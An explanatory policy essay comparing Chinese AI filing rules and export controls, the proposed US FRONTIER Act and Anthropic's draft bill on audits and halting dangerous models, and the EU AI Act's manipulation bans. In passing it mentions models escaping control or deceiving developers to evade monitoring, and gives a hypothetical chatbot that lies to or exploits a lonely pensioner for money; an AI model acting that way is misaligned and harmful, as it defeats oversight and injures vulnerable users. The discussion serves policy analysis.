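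The CAC's draft rules of December 2025 for chatbots that imitate a human companion told providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a person take over if a user threatened suicide. China's highest court has also issued an opinion on liability, summarised in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). Under it, someone harmed by AI software must show that the provider was at fault, but the provider owes more care as the software becomes more autonomous. This is far milder than the strict liability Weil wants.

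In October 2026 two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. The controls would apply when a company deploys a listed model on servers abroad but not when foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report. Open-source releases would get simplified licences. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would ban the export of models trained on what China classifies as "core data."

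The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), thinks Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply of open models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days after the proposal, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for open releases and overseas licensing.

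### Shares, party committees and money

The government can also influence developers without using AI rules. ByteDance runs Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. In 2021 a company owned by three state bodies, one of them under the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with special rights, including the right to name one of the three directors, and the company chose a CAC official. Senator Sanders's bill would also give the US government board seats, but through a 50% stake.

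The Communist Party also works inside companies. Chinese law requires them to allow party organisations and support their activities. In 2018, after regulators shut down a ByteDance joke app, the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised for content that clashed with socialist core values. He promised to strengthen the company's party work and expand its content review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. The threat of closure probably influenced ByteDance more than its party committee did, but the committee gave the party a permanent way to make demands of the company.

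Public funding gives the Chinese state influence over AI developers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. This helps chipmakers such as Huawei, but developers that rent those data centres may have to train on slower hardware. In July 2025, Shanghai offered companies 600 million yuan (about $84 million) in vouchers for computing power. A developer that depends on such vouchers has a reason to please the city even if no rule requires it.

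Subsidies and board seats are harder to challenge than the filing system, because a company that loses a subsidy or hears a complaint from a director may have no formal decision to contest. Anthropic could publicly refuse the Pentagon, sue it and win one of its two cases. A Chinese developer that did the same would take a much greater risk, because the regulator that accepts its filings may also have a nominee on the developer's board.

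### Development, security and speech

Chinese officials defend the system as a way to have both economic development and security. The Measures commit the state to "equal emphasis" on the two. President Xi Jinping said in 2014 that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). In a July 2026 speech, Xi encouraged open-source AI but also called for security, controllability and better protection against losing control of AI. "Security" and "safety" are usually the same word in Mandarin, so an official who uses it can mean protection against riots, cyberattacks and rogue AI at once.

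Chambers, a legal guide, contrasts this "development–security balance" with purely rights-based systems and says it protects social stability, among other things. In this view, a chatbot that millions consult resembles a broadcaster, and the state is already responsible for how broadcasters affect public order. Some Chinese scholars would make the approval system more selective. In 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by Zhou Hui drafted a model AI law that would require developers to get a permit only for activities on a "negative list" of high-risk AI, and to make a filing for everything else. The permit requirement would cover public services and, unlike the Measures, research and development.

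Critics object mainly to the system's effect on speech. The political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked several models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek refused 36%, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused less than 3%. An American who dislikes a chatbot's politics can switch to another, but every approved chatbot in China has to satisfy the same regulator.

Some of this control remains in the model wherever it is used, because developers train political restrictions into its weights. Foreign users can partly remove them if the weights are public. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions it had avoided. People in China could download that version too, but Webster notes that the most capable models may need millions of dollars' worth of hardware. The restrictions therefore fall mostly on ordinary Chinese users, who had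 no vote on them.

State direction also reduces the companies' independence. Reuters reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI whether to restrict foreign access to the companies' most advanced models, including unreleased ones. These companies earn money and attract engineers through their reputation abroad, which the state could damage for reasons unrelated to them.

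### Strong models under strict rules

China's experience counts against the view that requiring approval must cripple an AI industry. The filing rules took effect in August 2023. DeepSeek released R1 less than 18 months later, and Chinese developers now make the best models available for public download. Thierer argues from Europe, where heavy regulation coincided with a weak industry, but he also has to account for China.

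The strength of China's AI industry does not show that approval is harmless, because nobody knows how strong the industry would be without it. The rules also don't restrict training. A developer can train whatever model it likes and only has to adjust it before offering it to the public. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements on companies that compete so fiercely and update their models so fast. Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek are among the organisations that drafted the standard, which gives critics some reason to suspect regulatory capture.

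The system is weaker evidence about catastrophic risk. None of the 31 risks explicitly covers help with biological weapons or attacks on computer networks, or an AI escaping human control, though a regulator could fit some of these under illegal content. A model can also pass with 100 bad answers in 1,000. That may be tolerable for biased remarks, but even one accurate recipe for a pathogen would be too many. A test for such dangers would have to measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to misuse it, and officials would need the result before the developer published the weights.

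Webster does not think fear of dissidents will lead Beijing to stop open releases, because the government already monitors the platforms where dissidents would have to organise. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to do so. The October export proposal is consistent with this view, since the commerce ministry justified it partly by citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. But requiring a licence for exports would not stop a company from building such a system or using it in China.

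### Would rules at home hand the lead to China?

American opponents of regulation often answer any proposal by saying that China will not wait. This argument needs four premises.

1. The rule would slow American developers.
2. It would not slow Chinese developers as much, and their own government would not do so either.
3. The American lead is small enough to lose.
4. Losing it would be worse than the harm the rule prevents.

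Whether the first premise holds depends on the rule. If officials took two weeks to review each release, American customers would get each model two weeks later, but the developer could keep working on the next one. A rule that made research 10% slower would set developers back about 1.2 months every year, enough to use up a three-month lead in two and a half years if China kept its pace. China might slow down too, though, because developers who are behind learn from those ahead. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers.

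Chinese developers already need a kind of government approval that no American developer needs, so opponents of American rules can hardly call China unregulated. But China's approval system does little to slow the development of dangerous abilities, so an American rule aimed at those abilities would have no real Chinese counterpart.

The American lead over China is short. In December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro, China's best open model, was about three months behind the best American models on sale. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. American and British government testers had also rated leading Chinese models well behind in offensive cyber skills. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American developers have not released, so the full gap is probably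 larger.

Export controls are one way to protect the US lead while still regulating American developers. They work better on chips than on models, because a developer loses control of weights once it has published them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls still work if they apply at the right points. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped Chinese developers from freely renting American chips in overseas data centres. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how many times more computing power the United States would have than China under two policies.

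| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip industry grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent computing through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Enforce strict controls on chips and rentals | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict controls give America a wider margin in every case, but by 2030 China's own factories affect that margin about as much as American policy does. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November and whose company profits from chip sales, argued that tighter controls would only make China self-reliant sooner. Rhodium Group describes a view, which it attributes to Anthropic and many security hawks, that America can accept slowing its own development only if controls slow China too. Anthropic would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors, but the logic holds for anyone who accepts the third and fourth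 premises, and it makes export controls a condition for domestic rules that slow development.

The Chinese and American governments could also agree on limits. They have agreed to keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI. Neither step restricts developers, and a treaty against superintelligence would require far more trust or inspection. But if a model got out of control, a warning through the channel could help both countries, because the model would threaten computers in both.

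That possibility bears on the fourth premise, because a country can finish first and still lose everything. Suppose a cautious America has a 5% chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone and, if there is none, a 70% chance of staying ahead. Hurrying raises these to 10% and 85%. If an American lead is worth 1 and extinction 0, hurrying is better only if a Chinese lead is worth less than about two-thirds. Someone who expects permanent tyranny under Chinese leadership may put it far below that, but someone who expects life to go on much as before would not, and would accept caution even though it makes a Chinese lead more likely.

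## Audits and the power to stop a model: the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill

American developers, unlike Chinese ones, do not need the government to accept a chatbot before they offer it to the public. Three states require them to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, but Congress has passed no law on frontier models. Two proposals that circulated in Washington in 2026 would go further. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a dangerous model and defend the decision in court afterward. Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before it could stop a model.

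### Three state laws and no federal one

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports, protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for a violation. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act three months later. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the 15 days California normally allows. New York's legislature had also voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Hochul had that clause removed in negotiations. The main new feature of Illinois's SB 315 is a requirement for independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

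CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest ones failed and that those close to existing industry practice became law. Such laws still have some effect. A company can drop a voluntary safety plan when a competitor gets ahead, but under California's SB 53 it has to publish the change and justify it. Each developer still decides how much risk to accept, though, and the law gives no official the power to block a model's release.

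The House sent the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, to two committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026), and the House proposals under discussion since the November election may let stricter state laws stand. President Trump could veto any of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act is still the most detailed federal text available, and a new bill would probably borrow from it.

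### From licences to audits

The debate began with proposals for licensing. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. Critics said this would protect OpenAI from newcomers. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley unsuccessfully proposed a licensing body that September. In 2024 an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy, published a model law that would have created a federal agency to monitor AI hardware and given it emergency powers against imminent threats. The blogger Mowshowitz went through its provisions in *RTFB*.

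California's legislature came closer with SB 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have required them to be able to shut their models down. The original version also let the attorney general sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic objected to that power in a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a discussion on LessWrong. The company wanted "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement," with developers held responsible for catastrophes they caused. Legislators narrowed the power, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them.

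By June 2026 Anthropic had come to favour government action before harm occurs. The proposals in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* include "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) likens the plan to how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests aircraft. It contrasts the plan with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which an evaluator could not block a release.

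### Regulating models or regulating companies

SB 1047 applied to particular models. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a frontier law should instead apply to particular companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research each year.

Their first main reason was that a threshold based on training compute becomes outdated as developers find other ways to make a model more capable, such as letting it reason for longer before answering. Their second was that many of the dangers depend on how a company behaves across all its work. Weak security exposes every model the company has, and careless internal use can do harm before there is any release to regulate. A spending test also exempts small firms, which rarely train the most capable models.

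A spending threshold could miss a small firm that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. If the firm spent $50 million training a model that could design a pathogen, a law that began at $1 billion of spending would not apply to it. A law based on what models can do would cover the firm, but someone would have to test the model to know that the law applied.

According to the bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer's duties grow with its revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The revenue threshold for a "large" developer is $50 million.

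| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also register, publish and follow a risk framework, and pay for a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also let a licensed organisation judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

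Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter of 2026, so the leading developers would easily reach the top tier. But because a company has to meet both tests, a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a superintelligence and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would need neither a framework nor an audit. This is a serious gap in a bill that otherwise addresses internal use closely. Officials could not close it by regulation, because the bill allows them only to raise the thresholds.

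### What developers would have to do

Every frontier developer would have to publish a report, which the industry calls a model card, with each new model. It would describe the model's intended uses, the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in it. The developer could publish the report on the day of release, so outsiders would get no time to object beforehand. For a confidential release, such as one to a military customer, the developer could delay publication but would have to send the report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

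A large developer would have to state in its framework when it considers a model's abilities dangerous and how it decides whether to release the model or use it internally. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks and review them every year. To develop or run a frontier model, the company would also have to file a statement naming its main owners and pay a fee. This is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one, because the bill gives officials no grounds for rejecting a complete statement.

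Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, or within 24 hours if it threatened someone's life. Incidents include the theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model and, in some cases, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face would arguably have counted as a loss of control. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

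Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million per day for each violation. A single violation lasting a year would cost up to $365 million, about 1% of what Anthropic was spending on computing by late 2026. A rich company could treat that as a business expense. The federal Attorney General, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could also seek a court order to comply, which the company could not treat that way.

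### Two kinds of audit

The bill provides for a compliance auditor, who checks whether a company does what its framework promises, and an adequacy assessor, who checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company promises to test its models for help with biological weapons but has no plan for a model that sabotages its successor. If it ran all the biological tests, the compliance auditor would have nothing to criticise, but the adequacy assessor could report that the company had ignored a serious danger.

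Any competent outsider with no financial stake in the developer could do the compliance audit, but only an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department could assess adequacy. This organization would see unredacted records, interview staff and report at least every six months. Its reports would go to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not soften them first. The company would then have 14 days to say what it would change, and the organization another seven to say whether that was enough.

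Assessors would apply a cost-benefit test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A very useful model could therefore pass even if it had a considerable chance of killing people. Those people might get few of the benefits, and none would have consented, so a libertarian who follows Nozick has as much reason to object to this test as someone who fears extinction does.

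The bill itself does not require a company to follow the assessor's advice. A very large developer could learn that its model's risks outweighed its benefits, publish a redacted version of that finding and carry on, unless the danger was imminent. The bill leaves the Under Secretary to decide whether regulations should make some corrections compulsory.

The assessments would also start late. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would get another year after the first licence before they needed an assessor. Even if the Department issued a licence on the day the rules came out, that requirement might not begin until 18 months after the bill became law.

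### Who checks the checkers

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* supports the use of licensed assessors as a version of the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed in 2023. It predicts that former AI engineers and insurance veterans would start assessor organisations, which would compete on their track records.

Track records provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. But applicants would also have to submit their methods, and the Under Secretary could revoke a licence if the technology made those methods obsolete.

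Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except for wilful misconduct, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would take the work if one mistake could cost them trillions of dollars. But the immunity would also cover carelessness, so the main penalty for a careless assessor would be losing its licence.

Developers would choose and pay their own auditors. The bill forbids them to make the payment depend on the result, but it doesn't prevent a company from hiring a more lenient auditor the next year. Evidence from India suggests that this arrangement makes audits less reliable. In Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with several hundred plants, published in 2013. For half the plants, they assigned auditors at random,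 paid them from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than the usual ones to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they visited cut their pollution.

Congress could copy the random assignment once there were enough assessors. The bill already includes some of the other measures, since it would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check earlier findings. A second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney. AI audits would be harder to check because two competent teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone make a weapon.

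### Stopping a model under the FRONTIER Act

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit the development, internal use or release of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." "Imminent" means only "present or impending." A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, the same thresholds as in California's law. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

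The procedure has four steps.

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on the basis of a preliminary judgment. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of that request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To keep the model off the market, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and renewing it takes new findings.
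4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

A developer could have to wait 45 days before any judge looked at the facts, because only constitutional claims could go to court sooner. The Secretary or a chosen officer would conduct the hearing in the second step, so it would not be independent. Violating an order could carry penalties of $10 million a day and, if wilful, up to ten years in prison.

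In return, the bill would bar every other official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would end the informal interventions of 2026 that officials justified by citing such risk. It would not have prevented the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, which had a different justification.

### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic had been showing congressional offices its own draft bill, which *Politico* obtained and published on 16 October 2026. The company said the draft put its June proposals into legislative language. Anthropic would itself be subject to any such law.

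Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) sets out the draft's main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell the Department. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control.

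Anthropic's draft bill differs from the FRONTIER Act mainly in who judges the evaluators and who decides to stop a model. Evaluators could certify themselves, with no licence and no federal standards, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a court. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluators, although courts usually give an agency some benefit of the doubt on technical matters.

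| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the largest developers | Assessors with a federal licence | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who decides to stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington |
| When a court examines the evidence | After a final order, up to 45 days into a suspension | Before any order |
| How the court treats the Department's view | Upholds it unless it is arbitrary or unlawful | Gives it no special weight |

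Safety advocates attacked the draft within days. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He pointed out that the judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research, but thinks the draft's weaknesses matter far more.

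The draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set or update standards. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, in which it wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed."

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal affairs team, said that Anthropic would rewrite the clause on state laws and that it was probably time to look again at the thresholds. He defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard it against abuse. But he agreed that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

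### Two models before a judge

The phrase "foreseeable, imminent risk" is harder to apply than it looks. Two developers might each plan to release a model next week. Model A has a 90% chance of causing a cyberattack on a hospital network that kills 60 people. Model B has a 0.1% chance of helping someone release a pathogen that kills ten million. The expected death toll is 54 for Model A and 10,000 for Model B.

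A judge could stop Model A under the draft because its danger is likely, close and above the threshold. Whether the judge could stop Model B depends on what has to be imminent. If the disaster itself must be likely and near, Model B goes ahead, since there is a 99.9% chance that nothing will happen. If the risk only has to exist now, a judge could stop Model B as well, but the developer would argue that every frontier model carries some tiny risk of disaster and that Congress cannot have meant to let courts stop all of them. The reported terms set no minimum probability, so the judge would have to choose between these readings.

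The judge would also have to weigh the harm the order would cause. Suppose that holding either model back for 45 days, long enough to fix it, would cost the developer and its customers $5 billion, and that each life is worth $13 million.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 90% | 0.1% |
| Expected deaths | 54 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm | $0.7 billion | $130 billion |
| Can a court stop it if disaster must be more likely than not? | Yes | No |
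| Can a court stop it if any foreseeable chance is enough? | Yes | Yes |
| Can a court stop it if expected harm must exceed the cost of the order? | No | Yes |

The cost-benefit test reverses the first result. It stops Model B but releases Model A, although hardly anyone thinks a company may knowingly kill 60 people because its product is worth billions. A narrower order would partly solve this problem. If a court could block only Model A's hacking abilities, at a cost of $50 million, Model A would fail the cost-benefit test too. The FRONTIER Act expressly allows such partial orders.

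In practice, nobody would know that Model B's risk was 0.1%. Suppose some experts say 0.1%, others say the danger is imaginary, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the first group is right. Under the usual civil standard, the Department must prove that its facts are more likely true than not, so it loses. Yet the judge's own estimate still implies 4,000 expected deaths. The standard makes sense when a mistake in either direction does about the same harm, as in a dispute over a debt, but wrongly releasing Model B could do thousands of times more harm than wrongly delaying it.

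Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could probably stop either model. The risk has to be "material," and a 0.1% chance of ten million deaths surely is. A court would then ask only whether the Secretary's decision was reasonable.

### The case for a high bar

After its treatment by the Pentagon, Anthropic has good reason to distrust the officials who would have the power to stop a model. The president can also dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at any time. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who wanted a favour from a developer could threaten to suspend its best model for 45 days, and no judge could examine the facts in that time. The developer might well give in before the Secretary issued an order.

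The bill contains some protection against this. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, must publish final orders, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. But these safeguards apply only to orders. If the Secretary merely threatens to issue one, there is no document to send to Congress or publish.

False alarms are also expensive. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models a year and one of them is dangerous. A test that catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones will flag about six models, five of them safe. At $5 billion each, the mistaken suspensions cost about $25 billion a year. That is far too much to spend to stop Model A, but well worth spending to stop Model B if officials can tell a 0.1% risk from an imaginary one.

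### The case for a low bar

A court can compensate a developer for a wrongful delay if Congress allows it, but it cannot undo deaths or recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, concludes that the government has to be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that officials already do this informally, and says that their takedown of Anthropic's model Fable 5 damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. A formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court would be an improvement.

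Cimino had compared Anthropic's proposal to the emergency rules for dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz answers that those rules favor the government more, because a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer hears of it. Under the draft, the Department might also have little evidence beyond what it got from an evaluator the developer chose, and the judge would give that evaluator's opinion no special weight.

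The Institute for Security and Technology compared Anthropic's June plan to the FAA, whose handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm that a high bar for intervention can do. After one of the planes crashed in October 2018, the agency estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, and three days later the agency grounded the planes, which stayed grounded for 20 months. The agency had the legal power to act earlier, so its mistake was one of judgment, but acting earlier would have been even harder if it had needed to prove to a judge that a second crash was imminent.

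Both sides could get much of what they want if longer orders had to meet a higher standard. The Secretary could stop a model for ten days on a reasonable suspicion, but to keep it stopped longer would have to persuade a judge who owed the Department no deference. In the example above, ten days would cost about $1.1 billion, which is a tolerable price for a false alarm, and a Secretary with a grudge could do much less damage than in 45 days. The judge would still need a rule for cases like Model B, so Congress could tell courts to weigh the size of a disaster along with its probability, as the FRONTIER Act already requires its assessors to do.

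### What the states would lose

Both texts would override state law. The June discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the July bill has no expiry date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that duties already in force are not "new," but Hashim expects the bill to override all three laws.

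States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI and apply general law, including negligence law, to developers. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor, said in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that he prefers uniform standards to 50 different ones. Developers would also get something in exchange for tougher federal duties, and that exchange may be the only way to win Republican votes.

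Anthropic's draft would displace much the same laws and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder than today to get a court order against a dangerous model. In June, the company had said Congress should not override the states without a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. After the leak, Cimino said the new wording would make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

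Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, argues that a law which overrides the states should at least create "a federal regulatory regime that can evolve in time." The FRONTIER Act meets this condition better than Anthropic's draft, because the Under Secretary would rewrite the requirements as the technology changed. But the same official could write weak requirements, and California could not fill the gap. A state attorney general could sue only to enforce the federal rules.

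## Rules that protect human autonomy: the EU AI Act

Under either American text, the government could stop a model only to prevent a catastrophe, so it could not act against a chatbot for persuading a lonely pensioner to hand over his savings. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, covers harms of this size as well as catastrophes, partly to protect autonomy. People use "autonomy" to mean at least three different things, and each supports different rules.

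### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean freedom from interference, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin called negative liberty. *Digital Domination* (2025), by Matthew Hamilton, quotes his definition of it as being able to "act unobstructed by others." In this sense, nearly every AI rule reduces autonomy to some degree, both for the developer who has to change a product and for the adult who wanted it as it was.

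Autonomy can also mean the capacity to govern one's own choices. Suppose a gambling app uses predictions of when a man is too tired to stop. He can close the app, but he has little control over what he does. This meaning supports bans on manipulation and duties to tell people the truth.

The third meaning is non-domination, which Hamilton calls republican liberty. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master may live undisturbed for years, but he still has to keep the master happy. To be free he needs what Pettit calls "antipower," a way to hold the master to account. This meaning gives a reason for appeals and inspections even when the powerful behave well.

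| Meaning | What a loan applicant could object to | Rules it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from interference | An official who forbids a loan that he and the bank both want | Few beyond fraud and contract law |
| Capacity to govern one's own choices | An app that pushes him into a loan he does not understand | Bans on manipulation, duties to inform |
| Non-domination | A bank that can refuse him for any reason and need not give one | Explanations, appeals, outside inspection |

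Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, think non-domination adds little. They argue that the slave is unfree because his master would probably interfere if he disobeyed, so the likelihood of interference already explains the case. If likelihood is what matters, an AI developer with a long record of good conduct needs little supervision, but if the problem is the developer's power to interfere, a good record does not remove it.

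### Power over people who never dealt with the company

Hamilton applies the republican argument to advertising and social media. In one of his examples, a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser so that targeted advertisements will not reveal his plan to his partner. No one has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of an algorithm he cannot question.

He could at least stop using the website. A woman whose job application goes through a frontier model that the employer rents cannot avoid it by switching to another chatbot. She has no contract with the developer, which can alter the model and change her chances without knowing she exists. By Pettit's test, the developer can interfere in her choices and do so at will. Whether it can do so with impunity is less clear, since discrimination law and competitors restrain it somewhat.

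The argument fits accidents less well. Pettit counts an act as interference only if it is more or less intentional, so the July breach at Hugging Face was not itself an act of domination. A republican would still object that OpenAI alone decided how much risk Hugging Face would bear.

Hamilton also discusses a reply by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms may reduce domination because a machine has no will, and hunger or a bad mood can't affect how it assesses an application. But they accept that this works only if citizens have equal influence over the people in charge of the machine. The republican complaint is therefore about unaccountable owners, and it would apply equally to a human clerk with the same unchecked power.

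To contest a decision, the applicant would have to know that the employer used a model and get reasons specific enough to reveal a mistake. She would also need to reach someone who could change the result, at little cost and without fear of reprisal. But winning her case would not reduce the developer's power over everyone else. To limit that power, citizens need a public body that can inspect the model and order changes, and they need some control over that body.

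European law already provides some of these protections. The EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions since 2018. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That ruling gave borrowers a claim against a company most of them had never dealt with. Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them.

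### The ban on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5 of the Act bans companies and public authorities from using AI for certain practices, including manipulation. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the Act's official preamble, says manipulation is banned because such techniques subvert people's "autonomy, decision-making and free choices." *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists the conditions that must all be met for this ban to apply.

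1. A company sells an AI system in the EU, or somebody uses one there.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These distort people's behaviour, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. Somebody suffers significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The article also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, according to *Chapter II* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. This ban applies whatever technique the system uses. If a chatbot invents a medical emergency to get a pensioner's savings, it breaks the manipulation ban. If it never lies, but learns that he cannot refuse another hour of paid conversation and keeps offering one until he has spent €20,000, the exploitation ban may cover it. A wealthy 40-year-old who is just as lonely would have a weaker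 case, because the ban doesn't list loneliness, though a court might treat it as a social situation.

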